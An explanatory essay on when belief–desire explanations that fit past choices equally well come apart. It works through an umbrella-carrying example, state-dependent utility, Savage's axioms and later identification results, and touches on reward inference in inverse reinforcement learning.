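# When belief–desire explanations fit past behaviour equally well: what they predict under new options, new information and interventions

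## Explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, and when two explanations fit equally well

People commonly explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. For example, someone walked to the kitchen because she wanted tea and thought there was some left. The philosopher Donald Davidson called such a pair, which can also include a favourable attitude other than desire, a "primary reason" for the action it makes sense of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). People explain the behaviour of animals and machines in the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates a view of the philosopher Daniel Dennett with a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. That description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes, even if we never look inside the bear's head.

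One piece of behaviour usually fits many pairs of beliefs and desires. The woman in the kitchen may have wanted tea, or she may have wanted to get away from her guests and believed that none of them would follow. Some explanations that fit everything an agent has done so far equally well must disagree about what the agent would do with new options, with new information or in a changed world. Others need not disagree, and some never disagree about behaviour at all.

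### Expected utility

Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, represents the beliefs and desires in everyday explanations as numbers. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* starts with acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the agent, states are the external circumstances that determine what each act would lead to, and outcomes are the possible results. The agent has a degree of belief in each state, called a credence, which is a number between 0 and 1. Her credences over all the states add up to 1. She also assigns each outcome a number, its utility, for how much she wants it. Utility covers everything that moves her, from bodily cravings to moral principles, so the theory doesn't imply that she is selfish.

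The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each one weighted by her credence in the state that would bring it:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) · U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) · U(Oₙ)

In the textbook's example, an agent has credence 0.8 that a mushroom is a tasty paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a deadly death cap. A good meal has utility +1, going hungry −1 and death −100. Eating the mushroom has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and leaving it alone has −1. On the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the greatest expected utility, so she stays hungry even though the mushroom is probably fine.

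Utilities have no natural zero or unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Two explanations that differ only in their choice of zero and unit are the same explanation, so they do not count as rivals here.

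Maximising expected utility is a standard for rational agents, and many real agents fall short of it. A belief–desire hypothesis about real behaviour therefore has to specify three things: what the agent believes, what she wants and how she turns the two into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the third part the planner. It is a rule, rational or not, that takes in a reward function (the name for utilities in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards) and outputs behaviour. Their planner also includes any false beliefs the agent has, but here it is clearer to keep beliefs separate. Each way of splitting the agent's behaviour into these three parts is a decomposition of it.

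### Why a choice shows belief and desire only together

In the formula for expected utility, each credence multiplies a utility, and the choice depends only on the sums of these products. In the mushroom example, an onlooker who sees you leave the mushroom in the grass could therefore explain your choice in several ways. You may have the textbook's credences and utilities. You may be 99 per cent sure that the mushroom is harmless but rate death at −1000, so that eating it has an expected utility of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. Or you may be 90 per cent sure that it is a death cap but wrongly believe that death caps only cause a stomach ache, which you rate at −5, so that eating it has an expected utility of 0.1 − 4.5 = −4.4. In all three cases, going hungry, at −1, is better than eating the mushroom.

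This difficulty is usually called the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire (Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 both tried to solve it by looking at preferences over a very large range of gambles, but Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that even these preferences determine probability and utility only as a pair. In philosophy, Davidson held that a choice generally results from how much the agent values the possible consequences and how strongly she believes they will follow, while Dennett attributed beliefs and goals to anything whose behaviour they help us predict. The problem came up later in computer science, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), tried to recover a reward function from behaviour they assumed to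 be optimal. They named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that gives every outcome the same number.

In that last case, the onlooker knows the planner because the agent makes no mistakes, but still can't determine the agent's desires. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell noticed this problem in 1998, and that it remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Real agents make mistakes, so their planner is unknown too.

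Asking the agent what she believes and wants is sometimes sensible, but it does not by itself settle which explanation is right. Her answer is one more piece of behaviour that each explanation has to fit, and reading it as a report of her beliefs takes assumptions about her sincerity, her self-knowledge and what she means by her words. Ramsey distrusted introspection as a measure of how strongly we believe things and, on Bradley's account, admitted only evidence about the choices a person makes or would make. In the theory of interpretation that runs through Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), an interpreter must work out what a speaker's words mean as well as what she believes and wants.

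Philosophers also disagree about what the onlooker is looking for. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sketches the idea that having certain beliefs and desires just means acting in ways that would make sense given them. David Lewis and Davidson hoped that an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a person could use decision theory to work out what she believes and wants. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt this in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, arguing that on existing decision theories the procedure either leaves the correct interpretation open, does not apply to ordinary people, or needs information the interpreter cannot have. The dispute matters less for predicting behaviour than it might seem. Whether or not there is a further fact about what the agent "really" believes, two hypotheses are worth telling apart for prediction if she would act differently in some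 situation depending on which was true.

### The woman with the umbrella

In this numerical example, a woman takes an umbrella to work every morning. Each morning she has the same two options, carrying the umbrella or leaving it at home. She hears no forecast, and her opinion about the chance of rain does not change. Costs are easier to use here than utilities. A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so a rational agent picks the option with the lowest expected cost. Walking in dry weather without an umbrella has a cost of zero. Here are five hypotheses about her.

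**H1.** She believes the chance of rain is 0.8. Her utility falls by 0.5 if she carries the umbrella, whatever the weather, and by 1 if she gets caught in the rain without it.

**H2.** She thinks rain unlikely, with a chance of 0.2, but she hates getting wet. Carrying still costs 0.5, and getting caught costs 4.

**H3.** She thinks rain is unlikely (again 0.2) and hates getting wet (again 4), but the inconvenience of the umbrella depends on the weather. In the rain, the inconvenience is 2, because she has to hold the umbrella up against the wind and then find somewhere to put it while it drips. On a dry day, it is 0.125, because the umbrella stays in her bag.

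**H4.** She takes it purely from habit. She reaches for the hall stand on her way out, and her beliefs about the weather and her feelings about getting wet play no part.

**H5.** She has the beliefs of H1 and the opposite desires. She enjoys carrying the umbrella (a gain of 0.5) and enjoys getting soaked even more (a gain of 1). But she always chooses the option that she expects to satisfy her desires least.

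Under H1, H2 and H3, she carries the umbrella because carrying it has a lower expected cost than leaving it. Under H1, carrying costs 0.5 whatever happens, and leaving it has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Under H2, carrying also costs 0.5, and leaving it has an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Under H3, carrying has an expected cost of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.5, and leaving it 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. H4 fits because it does little more than restate the behaviour. Under H5, carrying has an expected gain of 0.5 and leaving it 0.8, so the perverse chooser carries the umbrella because that is the worse option.

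| | Her chance of rain | Cost of carrying (rain / dry) | Cost of getting caught | How she chooses | Expected cost: carry | Expected cost: leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | lowest expected cost | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H2 | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 4 | lowest expected cost | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H3 | 0.2 | 2 / 0.125 | 4 | lowest expected cost | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| H4 | any | any | any | habit | – | – |
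| H5 | 0.8 | −0.5 / −0.5 | −1 | highest expected cost | −0.5 | −0.8 |

H1 and H2 are different hypotheses, even allowing for a change of units, because a soaking is twice as bad as carrying the umbrella under H1 and eight times as bad under H2, and rescaling cannot alter that ratio. H3 has what economists call state-dependent utility, meaning that the same thing (here, an umbrella in the hand) is worth more or less to her depending on the state of the world. It is derived from H1 by exchanging probability for utility, a method Baccelli describes in general form. H4 and H5 follow recipes that Armstrong and Mindermann use to construct rival planner–reward pairs for any behaviour.

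Five is an arbitrary number. Suppose that k is how bad it is for her to carry the umbrella in any weather, c is how bad it is to get caught in the rain without it, and p is the chance she gives to rain. If she is rational, she carries the umbrella whenever p × c is greater than k. If k is 0.5, she carries it when p is 0.8 and c is above 0.625, when p is 0.2 and c is above 2.5, or when p is 0.01 and c is above 50. Her record of mornings shows only that p × c is greater than k, so every combination of values that satisfies this inequality fits the record.

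H1 to H3 give the same expected costs, although they would fit the record if they only ranked the options in the same order. The closer match matters because real people waver, and how often they do so might help to distinguish the hypotheses. In a common model of wavering, which Armstrong and Mindermann call noisy rationality, an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under all three hypotheses, a noisy chooser would carry the umbrella on about 57 per cent of mornings, since 1/(1 + e^−0.3) ≈ 0.57. An onlooker who knew how noisy she was could infer the gap of 0.3 between the two options from this frequency, but not which beliefs and desires produced it.

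### Observational equivalence

Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they give the same probabilities to all behaviour in the kind of situation observed so far. Under all five umbrella hypotheses, the probability that she carries the umbrella on the kind of morning described is 1, so they are observationally equivalent for such mornings.

This is a stronger condition than fitting the record. On a sixth hypothesis, she carries the umbrella every day except 29 February. This hypothesis fits any record that contains no 29 February. But if leap days are mornings of the same kind, it is not equivalent to the others, because a long enough record would distinguish it from them. No record of these mornings, however long, would distinguish H1 to H5 from one another. Statisticians call a quantity identified when the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. Her credence in rain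 is not identified on these mornings, so observing ten thousand more would narrow it down no further than ten do.

The qualification "in the kind of situation observed so far" matters just as much. Hypotheses are equivalent only over a range of situations, and those that predict the same behaviour over a narrow range may predict different behaviour over a wider one. Learning more about the weather, without learning more about her, does not help to decide between the hypotheses. An onlooker with a rain gauge might find that it rains on four mornings in five. He would then know that her opinion is accurate if H1 is true and badly wrong if H2 is. But to prefer H1 on that ground, he has to assume that her opinions about the weather are accurate. That may be reasonable if she has lived in the town for years, but her behaviour on these mornings does not establish it.

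### Tomorrow, a changed morning, and last Tuesday

If tomorrow is another morning from the same source, with the same frequencies of everything that matters, then the question of what she will do is in distribution, and all five hypotheses make the same prediction because they are equivalent. A neighbour who has no view about her mind and has only kept a tally of what she does will predict her just as well.

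An intervention sets part of a situation from outside, as when we hand her a forecast, offer her a lift or move her to a drier town. This is different from observing that part of the situation has a certain value. If we find the hall stand empty at nine o'clock, that is good evidence that she has gone to work, but if we empty it ourselves at seven, its being empty is no evidence that she has gone, and she has no umbrella to take. Bellot and colleagues make this distinction exact with structural causal models, in which an equation determines each variable from certain other variables and from unobserved factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations alone. They note that data collected without an intervention do not in general establish what would happen under one.

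We can ask what she would do if we gave her a forecast of a dry day some morning, or what she would have done last Tuesday if the radio had forecast one. The second question differs because last Tuesday has already happened, so we have to change the forecast while keeping whatever was peculiar to that day, such as a cold coming on or a new coat. Both are counterfactual queries in the broad sense, which covers what an agent would do as well as what she would have done. Writers on causal models often reserve "counterfactual" for questions like the second, which compare what the same person does on the same occasion under two settings that cannot both occur.

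Even a perfect experiment can leave such a question open. Suppose a man drinks either tea or coffee at breakfast, and his family tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to turn on the radio. He chooses tea half the time when the radio is on and half the time when it is off. Perhaps the radio makes no difference to him, and he is in the mood for tea on half of all mornings. Or perhaps on half of all mornings he wants tea with music and coffee in silence, and on the other half the reverse. Both accounts predict a half chance of tea on any future morning, whether the radio is on or off. But they differ about what he would have done last Tuesday, when the radio was on and he drank tea. If it had been off, he would still have drunk tea on the first account, but coffee on the second. More coin tosses could not show which account is right.

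## New options: what a changed menu reveals about beliefs and desires

Suppose a rental firm now offers the woman with the umbrella a third option. If it rains during her walk, a cyclist holds an umbrella over her for free. If the day stays dry, she owes the firm one coin. Under both H1 and H2, losing a coin lowers her utility by 1 in any weather, on the same scale as getting soaked or carrying an umbrella.

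Under H1, she gives dry weather a chance of 0.2, so renting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Carrying her own umbrella still costs 0.5, so she rents. Under H2, she gives dry weather a chance of 0.8, so renting has an expected cost of 0.8 and she keeps carrying her own. Her choice on a single morning with the new offer therefore separates H1 from H2, which no record of the old mornings could do.

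Under H3 she thinks dry weather likely, as under H2, but whether she rents depends on how much she minds losing a coin, which H3 did not specify. Its costs in the rain are four times those of H1 (2 against 0.5 for carrying, 4 against 1 for getting caught), and its cost of carrying on a dry day is a quarter of H1's. If coins follow the same pattern, perhaps because little bothers her in fine weather, losing one on a dry day costs her 0.25. Renting then has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as under H1, and she rents. If a lost coin cost her 1 in any weather, she would keep carrying, and the offer would separate H3 from H1 as well. From here on, H3 includes the assumption that coins follow the pattern.

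### Why the offer separates H2 from H1 but not H3

Here are the products of credence and cost that make up the expected costs.

| Credence × cost | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, in rain | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Carrying, when dry | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1 |
| Getting caught in rain | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
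| Losing a coin when dry | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 |

H1 and H2 divide the burden of carrying differently between rain and dry weather, but choices from the old menu depended only on the sum of the two parts, which is 0.5 under both hypotheses. The rental is a burden to her in only one kind of weather, so it involves only one of the two products. H3 has the same products as H1 in every row of the table.

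An onlooker who could set the rental fee might hope to measure her credence directly. He first has the firm charge only on dry days and finds the fee at which she is indifferent between renting and carrying. He then has it charge only on rainy days and finds the fee at which she is again indifferent. If p is her chance of rain and an umbrella or a coin matters equally to her in all weathers, the first fee divided by the second is p/(1 − p), however much she dislikes carrying. Under H1, the fees are 2.5 coins and 0.625 coins, so their ratio is 4 and p is 0.8. Under H2, the fees are swapped and p is 0.2, so the method gives her correct credence under either hypothesis.

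This is the idea behind measuring belief by betting. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, held that the terms on which someone would bet on an event reveal how probable they think it is. Yet under H3 the fees are again 2.5 and 0.625, because a coin is worth 4 to her in the rain and 0.25 when it is dry. The onlooker concludes that she gives rain a chance of 0.8, but she actually gives it 0.2.

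### Exchanging probability for utility

The onlooker would fail with any other offer too. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s, and let u be her utility. An act f leads to outcome f(s) in state s. Now take any other set of probabilities q that gives every state some chance. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(s) changes nothing:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s))

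The right-hand side is the expected utility of f for an agent whose credences are q and whose utility in each state is p(s)/q(s) times the original. Going from H1 to H3, the factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the rain and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 when it is dry. Since the equation holds for every act, the two agents rank every menu of acts in the same way, and if they waver they waver equally often. (In models where today's choice alters tomorrow's situation, changing the set of options raises further problems.)

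Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that this exchange between credences and utilities lets an onlooker attribute the same credences, such as an equal chance for every state, to all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms, however differently they behave. It also undermines the usual way of finding an event with probability 1/2. Suppose that, for any two prizes, an agent doesn't mind which she gets if an event happens and which she gets if it doesn't. Ramsey's followers take such an event to have probability 1/2 for her. Baccelli shows that she might equally give it 1/3, if prizes matter to her twice as much when it happens.

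New options can therefore reveal only the products of credence and utility. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, state the exact limit in a theorem from Peter Fishburn. If the options include lotteries with known odds, preferences over acts fix the product for every prize in every state, except for a common unit and a constant that may differ from state to state. The constants reflect how much the agent likes each state for its own sake. The woman might love rainy days or dread them, but her choices will be the same as long as nothing she does affects the weather.

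The exchange multiplies all utilities within any one state by the same positive number, so it preserves the order of the prizes, the relative sizes of the gaps between them and the agent's attitude to risk. Baccelli concludes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that choices essentially identify desires, as decision theorists usually measure them, but leave beliefs essentially unidentified. Choices do not even show which states the agent considers possible. If she is indifferent between all the prizes she might get in some state, she may be certain that it won't occur, or nothing may matter to her if it does.

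### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave a well-known example in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). There are three possible states of the world, in which a dollar buys 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively. The agent is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state and nothing in the other two. Someone eliciting her beliefs with dollar tickets would conclude that she gives each state a probability of 1/3.

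A second eliciter pays in yen. In the first state, 100 yen are worth a dollar, so a ticket paying 100 yen there is as good as a dollar ticket. In the second state, 100 yen are worth 0.8 of a dollar, and in the third about 0.667. If he assumes that a yen is worth the same to her in every state, he attributes these differences to her beliefs and divides each value by their total, 2.467, to get her probabilities.

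| Yen per dollar | Value of a $1 ticket | Probability from dollars | Value of a ¥100 ticket | Probability from yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.3333 | 1 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 1 | 0.3333 | 0.8 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.3333 | 0.667 | 0.2703 |

The eliciters can also ask how many guaranteed yen she would take in place of a guaranteed dollar. A guaranteed dollar is worth three dollar tickets to her and a guaranteed 100 yen are worth 2.467 tickets, so she would take 100 × 3/2.467, or 121.62, yen. An eliciter who assumed that both currencies had a constant value would conclude that this was the exchange rate in all three states, although it is not the rate in any of them.

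If the dollar has the same value to her in every state, the second eliciter's probabilities are wrong, and if the yen does, the first eliciter's are, even though she is perfectly coherent. More tickets would not help us choose between the two accounts, since both imply the same ranking of all bets in dollars, yen and mixtures of the two. We might favour the dollar if she lives and shops in Chicago. That is sensible, but it relies on what we know about her life, and even in Chicago grocery prices may move with the exchange rate.

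### Why Savage's axioms let the exchange through

Savage's theorem only seems to rule all this out. If preferences over acts satisfy certain axioms, the theorem derives from them a utility function and a single probability for each event. But that probability is unique only among representations in which utility does not depend on the state. Savage relied on two of the axioms, P3 and P4, to make utility independent of the state, and each does exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility.

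P3 requires that an agent who prefers one prize to another do so in every state that matters to her choices. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) gives the example of a walker in the park who prefers to have an umbrella if it rains and not to have one if it is sunny. His preference depends on the weather, so he violates P3.

P4 requires that the event an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates this with a case that Robert Aumann described in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants to know what Mr Smith, a surgeon, thinks of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets to find out. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely. His utility for money equals the amount if she lives, but if she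 dies he will become cautious and his utility will be the square root of the amount. He can bet on failure, or on an event to which he gives a chance of 1/10 and which can only happen if she survives. With a prize of 100, the unlikely event is the better bet, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of 9, failure is the better bet, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. The decision theorist would therefore infer from one prize that Mr Smith thinks failure less likely than the other event, and from the other prize that he thinks it more likely. This violates P4, so the decision theorist at least knows that something is wrong.

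Suppose instead that money would mean half as much to Mr Smith if his wife died. A bet of 100 on success is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a bet of 100 on failure is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. The ratio is two to one whatever the stakes, so his preferences satisfy P3, P4 and all the other axioms that they would satisfy if money meant the same to him whether she lived or died. Savage's method therefore gives success a probability of 2/3, although Mr Smith believes it is 1/2. Mrs Smith may then agree to the operation because she thinks her husband is more confident of success than he is.

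Baccelli also describes an expert on a country's politics who believes that a candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff could matter to her afterwards, so she won't bet anything on him. Someone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she is certain he will lose.

A stricter axiom of the same kind would not help, because Savage's axioms are conditions on preferences between acts, and the exchange only describes the same preferences in a second way. Any such condition that holds under one description also holds under the other.

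### Asking for comparisons across states

Under H1, the woman minds carrying an umbrella equally whether or not it rains, while under H3 she minds it sixteen times as much in the rain. If she could rank "carrying an umbrella on a rainy day" against "carrying an umbrella on a dry day", we would know which hypothesis to reject. No ordinary choice offers her that comparison, because she can choose whether to carry an umbrella but not whether it rains.

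Karni and Schmeidler add such comparisons to the theory. Their agent has preferences over acts and also over prize–state lotteries, which give known chances of getting a certain prize in a certain state. In their example, a football fan may watch a match in the stadium or on television. If he hears that the chance of rain is 15 per cent, he can easily compare a lottery that puts him in the stadium whatever the weather with one that puts him in front of the television whatever the weather. But the theory also requires him to rank getting wet in the stadium against watching television while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is hard to imagine him facing that choice in a real situation.

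A consistency axiom links the two sets of preferences. Roughly, if two options differ only in what happens in one state, the agent must rank them the same way in both settings, unless she treats that state as having no chance of occurring. Her choices among acts give the products of credence and utility, and her rankings of prize–state lotteries give the utilities, so dividing one by the other gives her credence. The calculation uses differences so that the constants for each state cancel. In the rain, the products for getting caught and for carrying differ by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If her rankings show that the utilities differ by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as H1 implies, her credence in rain is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they differ by 4 − 2 = 2, as H3 implies, her credence is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

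The probability is unique if, in every state, the agent prefers some prizes to others. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises the result, states that the probability is unique only conditional on the set of states in which not all prizes are equally desirable. The result therefore doesn't determine the probability held by the expert who would care about nothing after the election.

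Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use a different kind of supposition. They require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. We might ask the woman what she would do if she thought the chance of rain was 0.5. Under H1, carrying and leaving would each have an expected cost of 0.5, so she would be indifferent. Under H3, carrying would cost 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 1.0625 and leaving 0.5 × 4 = 2, so she would clearly prefer to carry. (Giving her a real forecast is a different test, because it changes what she believes.)

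Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, extends this approach from lotteries to prizes such as sums of money or bundles of goods. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* argues that the method doesn't guarantee a unique probability, because the hypothetical distribution is arbitrary. The same paper finds that an elaborated version of Karni and Schmeidler's original system does guarantee one.

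Even that guarantee holds only if the agent's answers about imaginary situations express the desires behind her real choices. The consistency axiom tests this only within each state, where H1 and H3 agree. A woman with H3's beliefs and desires could give H1's cross-state rankings, perhaps because she does not realise how much the rain affects her. She would still satisfy the axiom, and the method would return 0.8.

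### Agents who can influence the state

People do sometimes choose between states, or at least affect how likely they are. Karni and Schmeidler mention a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. His choice changes his probabilities of living longer or dying sooner, so it reveals something about how he compares outcomes across those states. Economists call this influence over probabilities moral hazard, and Jacques Drèze had already built a theory on it in 1961.

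For example, suppose the woman can leave home at seven or at eight and doesn't mind which. She thinks the chance of rain during her walk is 0.5 if she leaves at seven and 0.8 if she leaves at eight. Offered a prize worth 1 if it rains on her, she leaves at eight and values the bet at 0.8. Offered the same prize if she stays dry, she leaves at seven and values the bet at 0.5.

Now try the exchange. Suppose we multiply her utilities in the rain by a and her utilities in dry weather by b, and divide the probabilities to match. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 for both departure times:

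0.8/a + 0.2/b = 1

0.5/a + 0.5/b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so only the original probabilities work. If she could leave only at eight, we would have just the first equation, which has infinitely many solutions. H3 comes from the solution a = 4, b = 0.25.

Baccelli's Proposition 1 generalises this to an agent whose acts can affect the probabilities of n states. If n of the resulting probability distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others, there is no alternative representation with state-dependent utility. With three states, the distributions (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5) meet the condition. The distributions (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) do not, because the middle one is the average of the other two. The equations then have more than one solution, and an onlooker could replace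 the three distributions with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) while her choices stayed the same.

The proof assumes that there is a best and a worst act, that a finite number of distributions are enough to describe the agent's influence, and that each distribution gives every state some chance. It also assumes that the agent loses no utility by exerting her influence, or loses the same amount however she uses it. Getting up early is unpleasant, so this last assumption can fail. *Expected Utility in 3D* shows what can happen when it does. One act pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states, and another pays 2, 2 or 32. An agent with fixed probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, whose utility is the amount of money, values the first act the same as a certain 25 and the second the same as a certain 8. An agent whose probabilities and utilities both change with the act can value them the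 same way. For the first act, she has probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, and her utility is the square root of the amount. For the second, she has probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and her utility is the logarithm of the amount. Baccelli proves that this can be extended to all acts, so an agent who believes that she has influence may bet exactly like one who believes that she has none, and the onlooker faces the original exchange again.

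Proposition 1 needs one more assumption, which Baccelli thinks earlier writers left implicit. Utility may depend on the state, but it must do so in the same way for every act. In the umbrella example, a and b must be the same whether she bets on rain or on dry weather. Without this restriction, the onlooker can make a different exchange for each act, and influence rules out no hypotheses. Baccelli finds it hard to interpret utilities that vary in this way, and his assumption is logically weaker than Savage's, which excludes all state-dependence. But he admits that the two are methodologically comparable, because each excludes rival hypotheses that fit all the choices.

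### Is influence necessary?

Drèze and Aldo Rustichini claimed in 2004 that choices can separate probabilities from state-dependent utilities only to the extent that the agent can influence the states. Baccelli argues against this, noting that his proof relies only on the probabilities of the states varying from act to act, which can happen for reasons other than the agent's influence.

Suppose the woman has no control over the rain and can only narrow its chance to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. Being cautious, she judges each option by whichever chance in that range makes it look worst, a rule called maxmin expected utility. She therefore values a bet on rain at 0.5 and a bet on dry weather at 0.2. The two distributions that matter are the same as before, so they give the same two equations and the same single solution. Her choices then determine her whole range of chances, again assuming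 that state-dependence does not vary with the act. Most other departures from expected utility also attach different probabilities to different acts, so they too narrow down the possible beliefs and sometimes determine them completely.

The argument succeeds as a reply to Drèze and Rustichini, but it is less encouraging for someone trying to infer a stranger's beliefs, because he has to know which rule the agent follows and may not be able to work that out from her bets. A woman who judged each option by the chance of rain that made it look best would value a bet on rain at 0.8 and a bet on dry weather at 0.5, exactly like the woman who could choose when to leave. Baccelli notes that Drèze's own model of influence is indistinguishable in this way from a model of optimism. He also grants that a range of chances inferred from choices may reflect both what the agent believes and how she feels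 about uncertainty. The argument does not help at all if the agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility with no influence over the states.

### Assumptions that the choices cannot support

Every method that gets a definite credence out of choices relies on something beyond the choices themselves. De Finetti's and Savage's methods assume that prizes are worth the same in every state. Prize–state lotteries rely on what the agent says about comparisons she never faces. Proposition 1 excludes utilities whose dependence on the state varies with the act. To apply it to a real person, we must decide whether she can influence the states, and how burdensome that is for her, or is simply cautious or optimistic. Baccelli concluded in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices, and he describes his later possibility result as only a partial solution.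 Robert Nau went further, holding that true probability makes sense only as a basic notion, which people reveal by telling us.

For some purposes, it is enough to choose the probabilities by convention. Kenneth Arrow proved that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. With state-dependent utility, "expected return" has no definite meaning, because the probabilities can be traded off against the utilities. Karni and Schmeidler restore the result by choosing the probabilities for which a small gain adds the same utility in every state, starting from the investor's present wealth. For the woman with the umbrella, this means scaling the utilities so that a coin is worth 1 in all weathers, which gives rain a probability of 0.8 under both H1 and H3. Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that such probabilities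 need not represent what the investor believes, and the probabilities can change with the investor's wealth.

With the figure of 0.8, the rental firm could correctly predict which offers she accepts, at any fee and in any combination, without finding out whether H1 or H3 is true. But a neighbour who decided whether to take his own umbrella by watching whether she rented would be relying on her opinion of the weather, and under H3 he would infer the opposite of what she believes.

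## Changing what an agent knows or wants

An onlooker can also keep the woman's two options the same and change what she knows about the weather or how much she minds getting wet. New information can reach her in two ways that are easy to confuse. She may notice evidence, such as a red sky at sunset, and weigh it against what she already believes, or she may accept a forecaster's figure for the chance of rain in place of her own. A red sky can distinguish H1 from H2 but not from H3, whereas a forecast that she accepts can distinguish H1 from both.

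### A red sky

Suppose that a red sky is twice as likely on the evening before a dry day as before a rainy one, and that she knows this whichever hypothesis is true. To update on a red sky using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, she multiplies her credence in each kind of weather by the likelihood of the evidence (the probability of a red sky before such weather), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

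Under H1, the weights on rain and dry weather change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so her credence in rain falls to 0.8/1.2, or 2/3. Leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.67, which is still more than the 0.5 for carrying it, so she carries it. Under H2, her credence in rain falls from 0.2 to 1/9. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected loss of 4/9, or 0.44, which is less than 0.5, so she leaves it at home.

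Under H3 her chance of rain also falls to 1/9, and the expected cost of leaving the umbrella is again 0.44. But the umbrella will now probably stay in her bag all day, so the expected cost of carrying it also drops, to 2/9 + 0.125 × 8/9 = 0.33. This is less than 0.44, so she carries it, as under H1.

This would happen with any evidence whose likelihoods are the same under both hypotheses. Write p for H1's credences, q for H3's and L(s) for the likelihood of the evidence in state s. H3's utility in each state is p(s)/q(s) times H1's, so before the rescaling the two totals for an act f are equal:

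Σ q(s) · L(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) · L(s) · u(f(s))

The rescaling divides every act's total by the same number, 1.2 under H1 and 1.8 under H3, so it cannot change the order of the acts under either hypothesis.

It does change the size of the gap between them, which could matter if her choices are noisy. After a red sky, the noisy chooser described earlier would carry the umbrella on about 54 per cent of mornings under H1 and 53 per cent under H3. An onlooker would need several thousand such mornings to detect the difference, and would have to assume that a red sky doesn't change how erratic she is. The difference disappears if she plans in advance for every kind of sky, because she then weights each case by its probability, which cancels the rescaling.

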